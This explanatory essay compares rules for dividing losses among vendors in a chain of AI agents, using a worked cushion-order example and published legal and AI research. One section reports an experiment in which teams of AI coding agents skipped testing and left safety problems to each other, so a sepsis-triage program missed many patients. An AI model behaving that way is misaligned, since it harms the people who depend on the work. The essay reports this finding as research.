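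Much depends on what A must prove to avoid paying. If any evidence of another company's fault is enough, A can produce B's draft and pay nothing, even though A never compared $100,000 with $20,000. A better version of the rule would reduce what A owes only by the share of fault it proves against others. If A proved that B was 40% at fault and C 10%, A would still owe $45,000.

The presumption could be harsh on a two-person start-up whose agent relies on tools from very large companies. The start-up could refuse partners that won't sign receipts, but it may have no other supplier. A vendor might also avoid the presumption by selling software that the retailer runs and configures. The retailer could then count as the operator of the orchestrating agent and face the presumption itself.

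### Joint liability with recourse

Under joint liability, the retailer could collect its whole loss from whichever vendor was easiest to sue, and the vendors would divide the cost later. Each vendor would also have a reason to care whether its partners were competent and solvent.

An experiment with mock jurors is another argument for it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents among the victim, the company behind an AI system, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% put some blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of to the company. Part of that shift came from scaling up the other parties' shares to fill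 the gap, but in 26 of 95 answers the shift was larger than scaling would produce.

One participant first put 10% of the fault on the victim and 15% on the AI, then raised the victim's share to 25%. In a $90,000 case, that change would cost the victim $13,500.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Joint liability would help a victim when jurors blame a user who has no money, but it wouldn't restore the $13,500, because a court deducts the victim's own share first. Each scenario had only one company behind the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would divide fault among A, B and C.

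The obvious worry is that C, which earns $1,200 a year from B, could have to pay $90,000 before seeking repayment from the others. Some states make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it is at least 51% at fault. In the cushion case no vendor reaches 51%, so the retailer would have to collect from each one separately. Capping what a small supplier must pay would protect C more directly. The rest would fall to A and B, which can choose their suppliers.

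If C were bankrupt, A and B would have to cover its $9,000 share. Nguyen and colleagues found that American law usually divides such a shortfall in proportion to fault. A would then bear $50,000 and B $40,000.

### Division by fault

Dividing the loss by fault is the easiest rule to justify morally, because the most careless company pays the most and a small supplier that made a minor mistake pays little.

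Colorado has adopted this rule for one type of AI case. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summarises a 2026 act that governs how courts allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the act divides fault by relative responsibility without creating joint liability. It protects developers when a deployer uses a system for an unintended purpose. It also voids contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discrimination, so a powerful vendor can't make its customer cover the vendor's share.

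A court still has to find the percentages, and the evidence may not support any particular figure. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that no single agent may be fully responsible for a decision that many agents made. It suggests borrowing from corporate law, which holds a firm liable as one entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. A, B and C could set up a joint company that owed the retailer the whole $90,000. They would still have to agree on how to share its costs, but the retailer would not have to wait for them.

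The vendors could also deal with the lack of evidence by agreeing on default percentages, such as a third each, that apply unless someone proves a different division. But neither version of the rule protects the victim if a vendor goes bankrupt. If C couldn't pay its $9,000, the retailer would lose that amount.

### A liability shift for agents

A rule like the one for chip cards would make A bear the $90,000 loss, because A has no log entry for the agreed check. An administrator could decide the case in minutes, and every vendor would know beforehand which check to build.

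The rule covers only failures that someone anticipated. If the supplier packed cushions in twos, for example, C's error would lead to a $20,000 order, which A's check would pass. A company that has performed every listed check also has no reason to do more. The companies could add safeguards as new failures appear and agree on a fallback for losses the list doesn't cover. But they would need a network or a regulator that could enforce the list, and agent chains have neither.

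### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

A liability shift depends on judging in advance who can prevent a loss most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed that idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put each loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

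The earlier example had a 5% yearly chance of losing $90,000, or an average loss of $4,500 a year. Suppose A could remove the risk for $100 a year by checking totals, B for $1,000 by comparing each draft with its instructions, and C for $2,000 by verifying its data. If A bears the loss, it will spend $100 a year to remove the risk, whereas C would spend $2,000 for the same result if it bore the loss instead.

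The idea is harder to apply when the companies don't know one another's costs. *Least Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2004) shows that nobody can then predict whom a court will identify as the cheapest avoider. Prevention becomes a commons problem, in which each party takes too little care because care by one reduces the chance of liability for both.

Suppose only A and B could prevent the loss, each with a check that would cost A $3,000 a year and B $4,000. Either check would be worth buying to save $4,500. But if each company thinks it has a 50% chance of bearing the loss, it expects a check to save it only $2,250, so neither buys one. With three companies and equal chances, each would expect to save $1,500.

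Splitting the loss weakens incentives in the same way. If each vendor always paid a third, none would spend $2,000 on a check that saved the group $4,500.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that regulation removes the problem. If a rule requires A to check totals and B to preserve conditions, neither has to guess what the other will do. An agreed list of safeguards could do the same, provided that whoever writes it knows roughly what each check costs. That cost is easy to estimate for A's spending limit, but estimating it for C's data might take an audit.

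### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose what they call a liability firebreak for long delegation chains, in which a user can't reasonably be expected to audit every company. At certain points fixed by contract, an agent must do one of two things:

- It takes on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user.
- It stops and asks the human principal for fresh authority.

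In the cushion case, the natural place for a firebreak is just before the payment, the one step that nobody could undo. A would have to either accept responsibility for B's and C's mistakes or show the retailer the order and wait for approval.

They describe the liability as "non-transitive", which means at least that A could not tell the retailer to claim from B instead. It is less clear whether A could recover the money from B after paying the retailer. Elsewhere they expect each company to seek recourse from the next. If A could do so, it would charge much less for its promise.

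A has only $50,000 in the bank, so it can't cover a $90,000 loss itself, but an insurer could. If losses averaged $4,500 a year and the insurer expected to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, it would charge $7,500 a year. That is almost a third of the $24,000 A earns from the retailer. If blocking payments over the limit reduced the risk by 90%, the premium would fall to $750, which would give A a good reason to install the block. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, insurers set premiums by risk in this way and keep agents without adequate controls out of the market.

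The figures are hypothetical, and real insurers would have little loss history to calculate their own from. They could also face many losses at once. If a faulty update to A's agent caused the same mistake for 1,000 customers, the losses would total $90 million. Insurers would find it even harder to price cover for an unfamiliar Vendor D. A platform that connects agents might sell cover, much as acquirers take responsibility for their merchants, but the large platforms currently disclaim that responsibility in their terms.

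Tomašev and colleagues also suggest deposits. A company would put money into escrow before starting work and could lose it if a panel upheld a complaint. The customer would have to post a matching sum to complain. If A deposited $90,000, the retailer would need $90,000 to challenge the order. Deposits therefore suit small tasks better than large ones.

Asking first is much cheaper. A message showing 10,000 cushions, a $100,000 total and a final sale would probably have prevented the mistake. But if A asked about all 1,000 orders it placed in a year, the retailer's staff might approve them without reading the messages. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this "alarm fatigue" and recommend interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

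Approval can also move the loss back to the retailer, so a request for fresh authority should count only if it identifies what has changed from the original instructions. Otherwise A could escape liability by sending a long form. Tomašev and colleagues also fear that strong assurance could become a luxury, and they want minimum reliability for users who can't pay for more.

### The table in *Delegation Rights*

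Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider a related problem: who should control whether a person's agent may operate inside that person's account on a platform. They favour letting in agents that pass a certification test, and they propose how to divide responsibility when one causes harm:

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions beyond the agent's authority, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs, false claims of compliance, and ignoring usage limits or a withdrawal of permission |
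| Host platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, refusal to honour valid credentials or give logged reasons, and careless login or interface security |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using a sound agent unlawfully, or knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, unmanaged conflicts of interest, and failure to update standards or follow published procedures |

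In the cushions example, the table makes A responsible for spending beyond its authority. The retailer did none of the things on the account holder's list. The new bank terms, by contrast, make customers responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions.

Zhang and Xu state that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule. The table follows a separate principle, that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. This principle is close to Calabresi's idea and has the same difficulty when several companies are well placed. The table has only one row for agent providers, so it doesn't divide a loss between A and B, and it doesn't cover C's data tool. Zhang and Xu would support the table with insurance, bonds and fast dispute resolution.

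### Can a formula set the shares?

The Shapley value divides a joint result according to what each participant adds. Here, the calculation introduces the three faults one at a time and charges each company for the extra loss that appears when its fault is added. Because all three faults were necessary, the loss appears only when the third is added. Each company's fault comes third in two of the six possible orders, so each pays 2/6 of $90,000, or $30,000.

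The formula's result depends on how people count faults. B dropped the cancellation condition and also failed to compare the pack size with the supplier's catalogue. If those count separately, there are four necessary faults at $22,500 each, and B pays $45,000. The formula also ignores how easy each fault was to avoid, so a fault A could have avoided by comparing two numbers counts the same as one C could have avoided by checking a whole database.

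Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, offers a formula for delegation chains in particular. The number α (alpha) is the fraction of decision-making authority that one party passes to the next. Zero means that it keeps full control, and one means that the next agent acts alone. For a chain of k agents, the "accountability weight" of agent j is

w_j = (α_1 × … × α_j) × (1 − α_{j+1}),

and the last agent's weight is α_1 × … × α_k. An agent's weight is thus the authority that reached it, less whatever it passed on.

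Suppose the retailer passes 0.9 of its authority to A, A passes 0.8 of what it receives to B, and B passes 0.5 to C:

| Company | Calculation | Weight | Share of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 | $9,000 |
| A | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 | $16,200 |
| B | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 | $32,400 |
| C | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 | $32,400 |

The retailer's row is an addition to Sun's definition, which covers only the agents. A lemma in the paper states that the agents' weights add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.9. Each weight except the last is the difference between two successive products, so the sum reduces to α_1, where the proof has 1. The missing 0.1 is the authority that the retailer kept, and the total reaches 1 only if that share is included.

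The error is easy to fix, but the weights would still be a poor way to divide a loss because they measure delegation, not fault. If C's number had been right and A alone had ordered too much, C would still owe $32,400. A could also reduce its share by supervising less. If it passed all its authority to B, so that α_2 became 1, A would owe nothing instead of $16,200, while B and C would owe $40,500 each.

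Sun presents the weights as a basis for auditing safety incidents but reports no experiments. The weights may help an auditor see who controlled a decision, though this is doubtful for C, because a tool that looks up a number makes no decision.

### What happens when one agent is in charge of safety

When a rule makes everyone responsible, each participant may leave the problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents do this. (The lead author is not the Srinivasan who suggested the presumption.) They gave the same job either to a single Claude agent or to a team of nine, one manager and eight coders. One job was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under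 $1,000 per patient, but couldn't do both.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the gap was 59 percentage points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it after noticing. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across five models. On a second job, building a news recommender, the gap was smaller and the behaviours explained it less well.

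Naming one coder as safety lead, with power to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, enough to match a single agent on average. The effect varied between models but was more reliable when the manager also wrote a safety document, and the two together added about 32 points. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap with a single agent.

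This supports giving one company the final check, but the companies' situation differs from the experiment. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, had the same goal and shared one workspace, whereas A can't rewrite B's software and B may profit from a larger order. The agents also had no money at stake, so the experiment can't show how companies would respond to joint liability. The nearest equivalent to the safety lead is A's power to refuse B's draft. Srinivasan and colleagues give a reason to make A use that power, but their results don't show that A should bear the whole loss.

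### Combining the rules

| Rule | Victim's recovery | Incentive to take care | Need for logs | Burden on small vendors | If a vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | Good for outsiders, nothing for a deployer that is the victim | Weak for vendors | Very low | Low | Little effect on the victim |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's vendor | Good if that vendor can pay | Strong for that vendor | Low for the victim, high for the vendor | High for a small vendor that orchestrates | Victim loses if it is that vendor |
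| Joint liability | Best | Spread across vendors | Low for the victim, high for recourse | High | Other vendors cover the gap |
| Division by fault | Depends on proof against each vendor | Strong if the proof is accurate | High | Low for small mistakes | Victim bears the missing share |
| Missing safeguard | Good for listed failures | Strong for listed checks | One entry per check | High if a small vendor misses a check | Victim loses if it is the one that must pay |

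No rule is best on every criterion, but the companies can use one rule to pay the victim and another to settle up among themselves afterwards. Joint liability works well for paying the victim, who can recover the full loss from any one solvent company. The missing-safeguard rule works well for settling up because it costs little to apply and vendors can learn from it which safeguards to build. Default shares can cover losses that no listed safeguard addresses, with a cap on what small suppliers owe.

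In the cushion case, A would pay the retailer $90,000 straight away. If the only agreed safeguard was the limit check, A would bear the whole loss, and B would have no reason to stop dropping conditions. The list of safeguards should therefore also require B to return each condition with its draft. Both companies would then have missed a safeguard, and each would bear $45,000. C would pay nothing unless it had agreed to a safeguard of its own, such as stating the unit with every figure.

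A and B could write this arrangement into their contract now, but it would not bind a Vendor D that A's agent hired during the task. A should also bear D's share, because its agent chose D.
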